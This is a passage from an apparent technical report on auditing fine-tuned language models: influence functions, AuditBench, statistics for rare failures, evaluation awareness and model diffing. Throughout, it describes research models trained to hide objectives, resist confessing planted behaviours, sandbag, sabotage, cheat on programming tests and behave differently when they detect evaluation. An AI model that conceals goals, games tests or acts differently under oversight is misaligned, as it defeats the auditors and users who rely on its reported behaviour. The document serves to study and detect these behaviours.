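If reading the data isn't enough, an auditor can try to calculate which examples mattered. Testing a million examples one at a time by retraining without them would take a million training runs. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula:

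I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example and z′ is the answer to be explained, such as an insurance model's verdict against a driver. L is the loss, and the other terms work as follows:

- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training example. It has one number per weight, showing how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly.
- H, the Hessian, describes how the average training loss curves as the weights change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the example's gradient into the shift in weights that would follow if the example counted for slightly less. Where the loss is nearly flat, even a weak pull from one example can shift the weights a long way.
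- ∇L(z′)ᵀ converts that shift into a change in the loss on the answer. A positive score means that removing the example should make the answer less probable.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight θ, its loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)², and its training data are 100 numbers with an average of 3. Training sets θ to 3. The gradient is −3 for a training example of 6 and −2 for a query of 5, and H is 1, so the score is 6. Dividing the score by the number of training examples gives the predicted increase in the query's loss if the 6 is removed, which is 0.06. Retraining without the 6 raises the loss by 0.061.

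The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which seldom happens with language models. Two training runs on the same data can also differ by chance, and this difference may be large enough to hide the effect of one example. A group of examples can also have an effect that their individual scores don't reflect.

The Hessian is also far too large to compute. It has a row and a column for every trained weight, so even an adapter with 16.8 million weights would need about 280 trillion entries, or more than a petabyte of storage. A model with 7 billion weights would need about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Practical methods approximate the Hessian or, in the crudest case, leave it out, but they still have to compute a gradient for every training example they score. Sindlinger and colleagues scored a sample of about five million sentences because scoring everything would have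 taken too much computation. Their project used 1,730 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised processor), including training its small models and some failed runs.

### How well the estimates predict a real removal

*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains a common check on influence scores, in which researchers retrain the model on many random subsets of the data and compare the ranking of the actual outputs with the ranking the scores predicted. Other tests remove the examples with the highest scores. In *DATE-LM* (2025), researchers trained models on planted errors, such as the claim that an Italian cheese came from Canada. Removing the ten top-ranked examples for each subject and retraining made the errors less common, and influence methods reduced them more than simpler ways of choosing examples did.

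*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that how well data attribution works depends greatly on the method. The researchers removed the documents that each method ranked highest, retrained the model and measured how far its accuracy on facts fell. A larger fall meant that the method was better at finding documents the model relied on. With the usual loss function, the fall was 8% for a method called TRAK and 30% for one called EK-FAC. With a different loss function, it was 40% for TRAK, and 46% for EK-FAC when the researchers also counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document.

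The gradient of the usual loss shrinks as the model becomes more confident. For a token the model predicts with probability p, the gradient is 1 − p times that of the alternative loss, so at p = 0.99 it is a hundred times smaller. The words that state a well-learned fact can therefore receive almost no credit for it.

Repetition also made it harder to trace a fact to its source documents. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. When only one document stated a fact, TRAK found that document about 90% of the time. When 50 documents stated the same fact in different words, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them, and EK-FAC found 45%. Companies' fine-tuning sets often contain many examples of the same rule, so this problem could arise in practice. Simple word matching worked well on these tests, but only because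 the questions and documents shared distinctive words.

Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models with and without chosen sentences, then checked whether influence methods could find the sentences that had made the difference. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained it. For facts, at most 35% linked the two things in question, such as Paris and France. Many of the others mentioned only one of the two, but they may still have contributed, since a model can often predict an answer from how frequently a name occurs. Removing the sentences that supported the facts lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points, so a developer who deletes every statement of a fact from the training data can't assume that the model will no longer produce it.

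More accurate influence scores might not have explained the model's preference for owls either. All the number lists came from the same teacher model, so the influence was probably spread thinly over thousands of them. Even if a method had identified the most influential list, an auditor would have seen only three-digit numbers with no visible connection to owls.

### What a complete data record proves

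If a developer hands over every training example, the base model and all the training settings, this record proves where the model came from. An auditor can confirm that the developer excluded a forbidden source, look for incorrect answers in the examples and test the effect of removing some of them. With enough computing power, the auditor can also repeat the training to see whether it produces much the same model.

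The record should include each example's origin as well as its text. The owl lists looked like any other lists of numbers, but a note that a model had written them under a prompt about loving owls would have given an auditor something to investigate. The record should also include the user's side of each exchange, because only the user's messages distinguished the harmful insecure-code data from the harmless version.

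Predicting behaviour from such a record is much harder. Chen, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) with more than 5,000 questions about whether training a given model on a given dataset would increase a fault such as deception or sycophancy. They counted an increase only if it exceeded the change that harmless data caused in the same model. Leading language models that read samples of the data performed close to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.8% and Claude Fable 5 scored 51.0% on a test where guessing would give 50%.

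The researchers' own system did better, at 69.7%. One model rated the data for signs of corruption, and a simple formula combined those ratings with how common the fault usually was and how often the target model showed it before training. Given one case where the fault increased and one where it didn't, the system rated the first as riskier about 80% of the time. That could help a developer decide which datasets to inspect first, but it is far too unreliable to replace tests of the finished model. Chen and colleagues also measured the faults with multiple-choice questions, which are only a stand-in for open conversation. When they removed suspicious examples from a real dataset, the resulting models usually did better on those questions but showed little improvement in simulated conversations.

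The data-management objectives in aviation's draft rules for machine learning can therefore help establish a model's origin, but evidence of how it behaves has to come from the trained model. A carmaker that kept all 5,000 spoken requests from its fine-tuning could show that none of them taught the assistant to ignore a driver. It would still have to test the assistant, and retest it after changing the adapter's rank or the standing prompt, because either change can alter the assistant's behaviour without any change to the data.

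## AuditBench and the limits of testing a model by its outputs

An auditor can't reliably predict a fine-tuned model's behaviour from its training data, so they also have to examine the finished model. Researchers measure how well auditors do this by planting a known behaviour in a test model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it.

### Four teams search for a hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this kind of exercise in 2025. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, they trained a version of the company's language model, Claude, to seek high scores from reward models (which grade answers during reward training) rather than do what people wanted. They taught it 52 invented claims about what earns high scores, for instance that adding chocolate to a recipe does, whether or not it suits the dish. They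 then trained it to conceal its objective from anyone who asked.

Four teams investigated the model. Three had its weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send messages and read the answers, and it failed despite extensive efforts.

VentureBeat describes two of the methods that exposed the objective. The model had been trained to conceal the objective only when writing as the assistant. A chat model can continue any text, so researchers also had it write the user's next message, and in that role it sometimes revealed the objective. Researchers also used sparse autoencoders, which OpenAI used to find its toxic-persona feature, and identified features connected with the objective that became active even on innocuous questions.

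The exercise can't show whether the weights or the training data mattered more, because the successful teams had both. Four teams are also a very small sample, and no team can repeat the search once it knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes replacing the human teams with AI agents, which can start afresh any number of times. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and the ability to search the training data by meaning were both key to finding the objective. These rates may overstate the agents' ability, since Anthropic had developed them on the same test model.

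An auditor can also find many of a model's biases without finding their common cause. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (*Introspection Adapters*, 2026) trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned, and attached it to a replica of the 2025 model. In answers to 100 questions, the model described 16 of the 52 biases, compared with 2 without the adapter. None of the answers mentioned the objective behind the biases, which was to get high scores from reward models.

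### How AuditBench works

Testing on one model can't show whether an auditing tool works in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 test models built from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model with 70 billion weights. Each plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation, while others appear only in a particular context. One model praises everything that Anthropic's researchers show it but treats other users normally, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy.

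The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on demonstrations, 6,000 conversations of which half showed the behaviour, and others on descriptions, 40,000 invented documents reporting that evaluators had observed the behaviour in PRISM-4.

Many of the resulting models confessed, meaning that they stated the planted behaviour when questioned. In the first version of AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues measured confession rates of about 9% after training on demonstrations and 51% after training on descriptions. They therefore used an automated attacker to collect confessions and had a language model rewrite the answers to remove the admissions. A milder method trained the models only to imitate the rewritten answers. A stronger one also trained them to avoid the original confessions, and lowered the rates to about 1% and 2%, respectively. Combining 14 behaviours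 with two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession gives 56 models.

The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could hold ordinary conversations with the test model in every set-up, and in most it also had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and a language model checked whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers compared 13 set-ups and ran each one 16 times on every model, which made 896 runs per set-up.

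This scoring is generous because the agent had ten guesses and every model had a planted behaviour, so it never had to decide whether there was anything to find. Real auditors have to make that decision. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) mixed three harmless models with two that underperformed on purpose. Human examiners classified only one of the five correctly, and two once they could train the models.

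### Which tools found the planted behaviours

The most successful tools took the test model out of its role as an assistant. In text completion, the model continues raw text with no chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's message, as in the 2025 exercise. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues from there.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
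|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, with prompts the agent wrote itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion, with batches of prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with batches of prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with batches of prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| Results from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
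| Answers from a version of the model steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three techniques gave no added benefit when the agent had to write its own prompts, but they helped when a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and the agent received all the results.

The training method mattered even more than the tool. On models trained on descriptions, text completion with batches of prompts succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the milder training against confession and 82.6% after the stronger training. Its overall success rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged about 31% on models trained on demonstrations. This may be because a model trained on reports about itself reproduces parts of them when it continues raw text. Companies usually fine-tune on example answers, as a carmaker would for a voice assistant, so their auditors should probably expect a success rate closer to 31%.

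Five of the set-ups used white-box tools, which read or change the model's activations. These set-ups raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on descriptions and given the milder training against confession, but made almost no difference on models trained on demonstrations. The best of them included activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words.

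The best tool depends on the behaviour, which average scores don't show. One model argued against AI regulation, but only in discussions of specific laws. The agent never identified this in 16 runs with ordinary chat. It succeeded 3 times with a sparse autoencoder, 14 times with an activation oracle and 16 times with user sampling. For the model that praised Anthropic's researchers, none of the white-box tools helped. User sampling worked in 15 or 16 of 16 runs, because the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated users from different companies.

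### Why a good tool may not help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also asked a language model whether each tool's output, judged on its own, contained strong evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools did well on this measure but didn't improve the agent's success rate. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

Part of the explanation is that the agent used its tools badly. It typically tried user sampling only five to ten times before returning to ordinary chat, even when told to use it often. When prefilling, it often chose opening words the model would probably have written anyway.

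A tool can also distract the agent. With a model that defers to mistaken users, the agent identified the behaviour in 41 of 64 runs when it had Petri's results, up from 17 with chat alone. But with a model that withholds information to protect animals, its successes fell from 60 runs to 37, because it relied on Petri's transcripts and explored less. Steering towards honesty did worse, since it often made models claim faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

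An agent can have relevant evidence and still miss the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced the expected test results and nothing else. The sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating.

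A stronger agent or a human expert might close some of this gap. In Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues' *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. However, the researchers had not trained the saboteurs in concealment.

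Some models in AuditBench's first set also had a fault that nobody had planted. After finishing a reply, they went on to write the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues noticed this when they scanned 11,060 of the agent's transcripts for unintended behaviour, and a targeted check found it in 20.3% of a sample. They traced it to the stronger training against confession, where an average of 11.2% of the training pairs contained a user's message in place of the assistant's. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. An auditor would have needed both the outputs and the training data to find the fault and explain it.

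### How many clean tests are enough

Finding a behaviour that a model shows often is easier than proving that a dangerous one is rare. Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of requests. The probability that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. The 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate at which a completely clean run would have a probability of only 5%:

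e⁻ⁿᵖ = 0.05, so p = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

After 300 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tests without a failure. If one of those tests fails, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of tests, or 1.6 in 100,000. The tester would then need about 474,000 tests in total, with no further failures, to show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. Even that rate would be far too high for aircraft functions at the highest design assurance level, which covers functions whose failure could be catastrophic.

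A person would need 5,000 hours to check 300,000 answers at one minute each. A program is faster, but if it misses a fifth of the failures, the 300,000 tests provide only as much evidence as 240,000 tests in which every failure is caught.

The rule also requires the tests to be independent and representative, which is hard to justify for open-ended text. Representative tests are a random sample of what users will send, but before launch there are no real requests to sample. A carmaker could use recordings from an earlier voice assistant, but drivers may speak differently to a new one once they learn what it can do. If the carmaker writes the tests itself, they will reflect what its staff thought of. Suppose 1% of real requests are of a kind that the tests omit, and the model fails on half of those. It then fails on 1 request in 200, and passing any number of tests of the other kinds will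 not reveal this.

Conversations make the sampling harder, because each reply depends on everything before it. One of AuditBench's planted behaviours is to become drastically more cheerful as a conversation goes on, which single-message tests would miss.

Tests also lose their value when developers train against them. If a developer corrects every failure and runs the same tests again, passing may show only that the model has learned those cases. Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

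### Repeated questions and new wordings

A correct answer is also weaker evidence than it seems that the model will succeed on the next attempt. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, and those in each family require the same skill but differ in names, word order or layout.

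The researchers asked each model every question six times. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The researchers then estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The average for the same five models was 85.8%.

Random errors would have produced a much bigger drop. A model with an independent 96.9% probability of getting each answer right would get 16 in a row only about 60% of the time. Errors cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. Repeating a question the model has already passed therefore adds much less evidence than asking a new one. Making the outputs repeatable wouldn't correct the answers that are wrong every time.

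New wordings are more informative. When one of the 12 best models made any errors in a family of four questions, they were usually all on the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, but the models gave only 11 wrong answers out of 324 on the other three. A tester who had written only one of those three would probably have missed the problem.

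Different wordings of the same question still aren't fully independent tests. Kelly and colleagues report correlations within families of 0.09 to 0.20 for the 12 best models, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A carmaker might reach 300,000 tests by writing 100 wordings for each of 3,000 situations. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wordings per situation and ρ is the correlation. With these correlations, the 300,000 tests count as about 14,000 to 30,000 independent ones. The 3/n rule then gives an upper bound between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 10,000, instead of 1 in 100,000. The correction is only approximate for rare failures, and requests to a car may be more or less alike than these questions.

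Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so the 85.8% figure does not estimate everyday reliability. Errors in reading images also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. On text-only families, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the stricter measure.

### Models that recognise a test

Testing also relies on a model behaving the same way in use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models can often recognise an evaluation, and introduces a tool for measuring how reliably they do so. This matters even if a model has no intention to deceive. Its output depends on the whole input, so any feature that distinguishes test prompts from real ones can affect its answers.

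*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

It is less clear how much recognizing a test changes what a model does. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic adjusted the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its recognition of tests. The model then became more likely to take misaligned actions in some scenarios designed to tempt it. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Knecht and colleagues that a reasoning model's remarks about being tested make little difference to what it does. Counting such remarks gives only a lower bound on how often models recognize tests,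 because a model may distinguish tests from real use without writing anything about it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that every model it examined distinguished the two internally in at least some layers.

In 2025, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during tests as it did with real users. An auditor needs white-box access to adjust activations. An auditor with only black-box access can make tests resemble real requests as closely as possible and compare the failure rate in tests with the rate in service, but can measure the rate in service only after people have started using the product.

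Cryptographers have also proved that, under standard assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant a behaviour that no feasible amount of black-box testing will find.

### How much access an auditor needs

Casper and colleagues argue against relying on black-box access mainly because a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions. The results also depend on which inputs the auditors choose. With this access, auditors can't study the parts of a system separately, so they may not be able to tell whether the model is safe or a filter is blocking its unsafe answers. They also can't rely on the model's explanations, which tend not to match the process that produced the answer. When they do find a fault, they learn little about how to fix it.

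Casper and colleagues expect more from white-box access for three reasons:

- Auditors can use gradients, which show how the output responds to each part of the input, to search for inputs that make the model fail. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from searches of this kind on open models, which researchers then tried on the closed ones.
- Further training can bring out harmful abilities that earlier safety training had only suppressed.
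- Auditors can look for evidence that a fault is absent. If nobody can tell from a model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, this is stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander to users' politics than any number of neutral answers.

Outside-the-box access helps auditors choose their tests and trace faults to their source, as OpenAI did with the goblins, and as Sheshadri and colleagues did with the faulty training pairs.

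AuditBench seems to contradict part of this argument, since its three best tools used only inputs and outputs and beat every tool that read activations. On the forum LessWrong, where the team had announced AuditBench, one reader was surprised that training against black-box attacks had weakened the white-box tools as much as the black-box ones. The reader took this as evidence against using current interpretability methods for audits. Another agreed, but thought it counted mainly against the methods tried so far, because many others are possible.

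The label "black-box" also covers more access here than many auditors have. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with only ordinary chat access, which Sheshadri and colleagues describe as similar to what most companies offer through their online services. Text completion and user sampling require the auditor to remove or rewrite the hidden markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies, and prefilling requires control over the start of the reply. The researchers gave the agent batches of varied prompts only alongside these techniques, so AuditBench doesn't show how well varied prompts would work through an ordinary chat service.

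AuditBench also tested only some of the methods that Casper and colleagues recommend. The agent couldn't train the test models further, search for failures with gradients or read the training data, although searching the data was important to success in the 2025 exercise. No set-up compared a test model with its base model, as *Diff Mining* (2026) does. In Shenoy and colleagues' comparison, their adapter, which requires access to the weights, reached 59% on AuditBench and the next-best tool reached 53%. Those results don't match the corrected figures, in which the best prompting tool reached 58.0%, so it is unclear which is now ahead.

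AuditBench gives good reason to begin an audit with many varied prompts and to ask the developer for control over the raw text format, but little reason to stop there. Auditors using the best tool still missed the behaviour in 42% of runs, even though they had ten guesses and there was certainly something to find. The benchmark also scores only whether an auditor can name a behaviour, while a vehicle authority needs to know how rare a failure is, what caused it and whether a repair has worked. Testing with prompts can show how rare a failure is only within the limits of the 3/n rule. Finding the cause and checking the repair usually require the weights, the training records or both.

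Developers may object that such access puts their trade secrets at risk. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can run white-box tests through a controlled interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or work on the developer's premises under confidentiality agreements. They cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to examine nuclear facilities on site.

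## Diff Mining and the comparison of a fine-tuned model with its base

The auditing agent in AuditBench could examine only the finished model, so it had to search everything the model could do for one planted behaviour. A fine-tuned model gets most of its abilities from its base model, so an auditor who has both can look only for what fine-tuning changed. Researchers call this model diffing, after the programmers' tool that lists the lines that differ between two versions of a file.

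Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights shows exactly what changed, but the result is millions or billions of numbers without labels, unlike a comparison of two versions of a program, where a programmer can read each changed line. Most methods therefore run both models on the same text and compare something easier to interpret, such as their activations or their scores for the next token.

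### Subtracting one model's scores from the other's

Kocher, West and colleagues describe one of the simplest methods in *Diff Mining*, which they published in August 2026. It works as follows:

1. The auditor collects about 1,000 pieces of ordinary web text, which need have nothing to do with the fine-tuning, and cuts each to its first 30 tokens.
2. Both models read every piece. At each of the 30,000 positions, each model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, as it would before choosing the next word.
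3. For each token, a program subtracts the base model's score from the fine-tuned model's score.
4. At each position, the program keeps the 100 tokens whose scores rose most.
5. It counts how often each token was among those 100, and lists the 100 most frequent.
6. A person or a language model reads the list, guesses what the fine-tuning was about and tests the guess by questioning both models.

This invented example uses a vocabulary of four tokens. A supplier has fine-tuned a car's voice assistant, and some of the training examples steered drivers towards toll roads. The base and fine-tuned models both receive the input "Tomorrow we expect".

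| Token | Base score | Fine-tuned score | Difference | Base probability | Fine-tuned probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rain | 4.0 | 4.1 | +0.1 | 61.1% | 67.1% |
| sun | 3.5 | 3.3 | −0.2 | 37.0% | 30.2% |
| home | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| toll | −3.0 | −0.5 | +2.5 | 0.06% | 0.67% |

The fine-tuned model would still write "toll" here less than once in a hundred tries, so someone reading its answers would probably notice nothing. But the score for "toll" has risen far more than any other. If this happened at many other positions, "toll" would come first in the count, even though none of the text was about roads.

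### What the lists revealed

The researchers tried the method on the replica of Anthropic's 2025 test model, with its 52 planted claims about reward models. One pass over ordinary web text produced tokens related to at least a third of the claims, including these:

| Tokens in the list | Planted claim |
|---|---|
| Kotlin | Code in the language Kotlin scores lower if it uses nullable types |
| chocolate | Recipes score higher if they include chocolate, even where it doesn't belong |
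| atomic, iron, aluminum, calcium | Answers that mention a chemical element score higher if they give its atomic number |
| population | Answers that mention a country score higher if they give its population in brackets |

The four most frequent tokens were all forms of "AI", which the researchers connect with AI reward models, the common theme of the claims. "Kotlin" was among the 100 biggest rises at 14.9% of positions. A token picked at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would be among them at only 0.1% of positions. Frequency alone doesn't prove that a token matters, because the list also contained "XYZ", several digits and words such as "for" and "in".

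The researchers knew all 52 claims when they matched tokens to them, and some of the matches are loose. For example, they matched "math" to the claim that answers to maths problems score higher if they reassure the user that maths can be difficult. An auditor who saw only "math" would be unlikely to guess that claim. "Kotlin" is more useful because it gives the auditor a specific topic to test, but the auditor would still have to discover that the claim concerned nullable types.

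The results also depend on which text the method is run on. With multilingual text, it found words for colours, which match a claim that Spanish answers score higher if they mention a colour. With school maths problems, it found "odds", which matches a claim about how to write probabilities. An auditor who used only English web text would have missed both, so it makes sense to run the method on several kinds of text, including text from the product's own field.

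Diff Mining also worked in a case where reading the training data would not have helped. Fine-tuning on lists of numbers alone had given one test model a preference for cats, an effect called subliminal learning. The method's list of changed tokens for this model included "cats", "kitten" and "furry".

A single list can mix several subjects. To separate them, the researchers put the score increases in a table with a row for each position and a column for each token, then used non-negative matrix factorisation, a standard technique, to group tokens whose scores tended to rise together. They tested this on a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes and about comments in Python code. One group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly programming words. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which the model had learned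 from the headings of the training documents although nobody intended it to.

Most of these were test models, but comparison can also show how released models were trained. A version of Llama trained on the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, had "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps" near the top of its list. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtracted the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and looked for the directions of greatest change. In commercial OLMo, Llama and Qwen models, they found signs of training on mathematics, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

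### Why narrow fine-tuning is easy to read

Diff Mining builds on a result about activations in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). Minder, Dumas and colleagues ran each fine-tuned model and its base on 10,000 pieces of web text. They subtracted the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's in a middle layer, and averaged the differences at each of the first five tokens.

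The researchers interpreted these averages in two ways. They converted each average into the tokens it corresponded to most closely. They also scaled the averages up and added them to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary prompts. With this second method, a model trained on false facts about baking responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with something like a cake recipe.

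The researchers gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 test models had learned. The agent could also send five prompts to both the test model and its base. It identified the broad subject for 91% of the models, while an agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Both agents did worse on details. The agent with the results scored at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the models, and the agent without them did so for 1%.

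Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by keeping baking slightly active on every text. To test this, they took the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the average difference from the base model and replaced it with the base model's values. The loss rose on the fine-tuning data, so the trace had been helping there. On ordinary web text the loss fell for two of the three models, as expected if the trace did harm outside the fine-tuning data.

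This is also why the researchers warn against trusting results from such models. Broad training that turns a base model into a chat assistant left few traces or none, and more realistic training for a particular field left weaker ones. Mixing general web text into the fine-tuning data made the traces much fainter, even with only one part web text to ten parts original data. With equal amounts, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. Mixing also made some models worse at learning the false facts, which is a drawback for anyone using it to hide the training, but many developers mix their data for other reasons. A method that succeeds on a model fine-tuned only on baking documents may therefore fail on a commercial product.

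Diff Mining did better than the activation method in these harder conditions. The researchers compared the two on versions of one small model, with training data that ranged from baking documents alone to two parts web text for each part baking. At every ratio, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens and the agent scored higher with its list. This is probably because Diff Mining can pick up changes in very improbable tokens, like "toll" in the example, while the activation method needs a strong and constant signal. But the comparison covers only one model and one subject, and Minder and Dumas worked on both methods.

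Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, use the same information to write text instead of a list of tokens. At each step they choose the next token from probabilities that exaggerate the difference between the models:

log p = (1 + β) log p(fine-tuned) − β log p(base) + a constant

With β = 1, this would raise "toll" in the invented example from 0.67% to about 7.5%. To avoid producing nonsense, the method also excludes any token less than a tenth as probable as the fine-tuned model's most probable token, which would rule out "toll" after "Tomorrow we expect". The researchers therefore start from openings such as "The" or "In", after which no word is very likely and words about a learned subject can appear.

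The resulting texts often contained exact drug names, numbers and procedures from the training documents. In 16 of 20 tests, the average score was at least 4 out of 5, a score that required at least two such details. The activation method averaged 2.4. When the researchers trained a small model on a mix of four reasoning datasets, the new method also identified all four subjects.

The texts repeatedly mentioned a Dr. Elena Rodriguez, a fictitious expert on cakes, drug approval and Roman concrete. The language model that wrote the training documents often made her up, and in four of the five sets she appeared in between 25% and 56% of the documents. In the fifth, about cakes, she appeared in only 0.5% of the documents but in 49% of the texts from the fine-tuned models. Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base can therefore reveal an accident in the training data that the data's makers hadn't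 noticed, but how often something appears in the output doesn't reliably show how often it appeared in the data.

It isn't clear that looking inside the models adds much. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) found that a language model asked to describe how two models' answers differ did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders. A crosscoder learns a single set of internal features for both models and looks for those that changed, but earlier versions struggled with narrow fine-tuning. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) reports that an improved version isolates the features behind a planted behaviour, but it performs only as well as the methods that don't use learned features.

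### Retraining part of a model to test a suspicion

Diff Mining can suggest what a model has learned when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for auditors who already suspect a particular behaviour but can't find a prompt that triggers it. The auditor trains a copy of the model to show the behaviour openly and measures how readily it learns. A model that already behaves this way in some hidden context should need only a small change to do so everywhere, while another model would have to learn the behaviour from scratch.

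The auditor writes a few hundred blatant examples of the behaviour and trains the copy on them for about 100 steps, changing only a random fraction of the trainable parameters. A language model then scores how strongly the copy shows the behaviour in answers to new prompts. The auditor divides this score by the score after training all the parameters, to account for some behaviours being harder to learn than others. If the fraction is too small, no model learns anything, and if it is too large, every model learns the behaviour. The useful range was mostly between 3% and 25%.

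A score is hard to interpret without a control. One kind of control is a similar model that the auditor believes doesn't have the behaviour. The other is a set of examples of a different behaviour, which should be harder for the suspect model to learn. The first control is unreliable if the similar model does have the behaviour, and the second is unreliable if the suspect model already has the different one.

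Kane and colleagues first planted five behaviours, such as leaving out safety warnings, in versions of a model with 8 billion parameters. Each behaviour appeared only when the standing instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. Ten methods of getting a model to disclose its hidden behaviour produced the same results from these models as from well-behaved controls. Training 5% of the parameters distinguished the model with the planted behaviour from its control in all five pairs. The researchers also compared how readily each model learned each of the five behaviours. Four models readily learned only their own hidden behaviour. The exception was the model that left long tasks unfinished, a behaviour that every model was slow to learn.

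They also separated seven AuditBench models from the model they were built on, using examples that were related to the planted behaviour but not direct instances of it. For a model that argued against AI laws, the examples dismissed companies' internal safety checks. However, only these seven of the 13 models had passed a screening test, which required them to show their behaviour clearly when prompted in the right way. Subtler models, including one that flattered users and one that favoured Russia's interests, had failed. The perfect score therefore doesn't cover the models that would be hardest to audit.

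The natural cases are more persuasive because nobody had planted the behaviours. Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to express what looks like emotional distress after several exchanges. Training 15% to 25% of an adapter brought this out almost as fully as training all of it, but not in two similar models without the tendency. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it has no way to run it. An earlier large search had found prompts that caused this, but none that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. Training 5% of the adapter reached 64% of the full score for the false claims about code and 0% for the other two behaviours.

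Kane and colleagues have not measured how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm. The method also doesn't identify the situation in which a behaviour occurs. A carmaker that suspects its assistant sometimes ignores requests to hand back control could use the method to check, but its engineers wouldn't learn from a positive result which requests the assistant ignores.

### Checking a supplier's model against what the customer ordered

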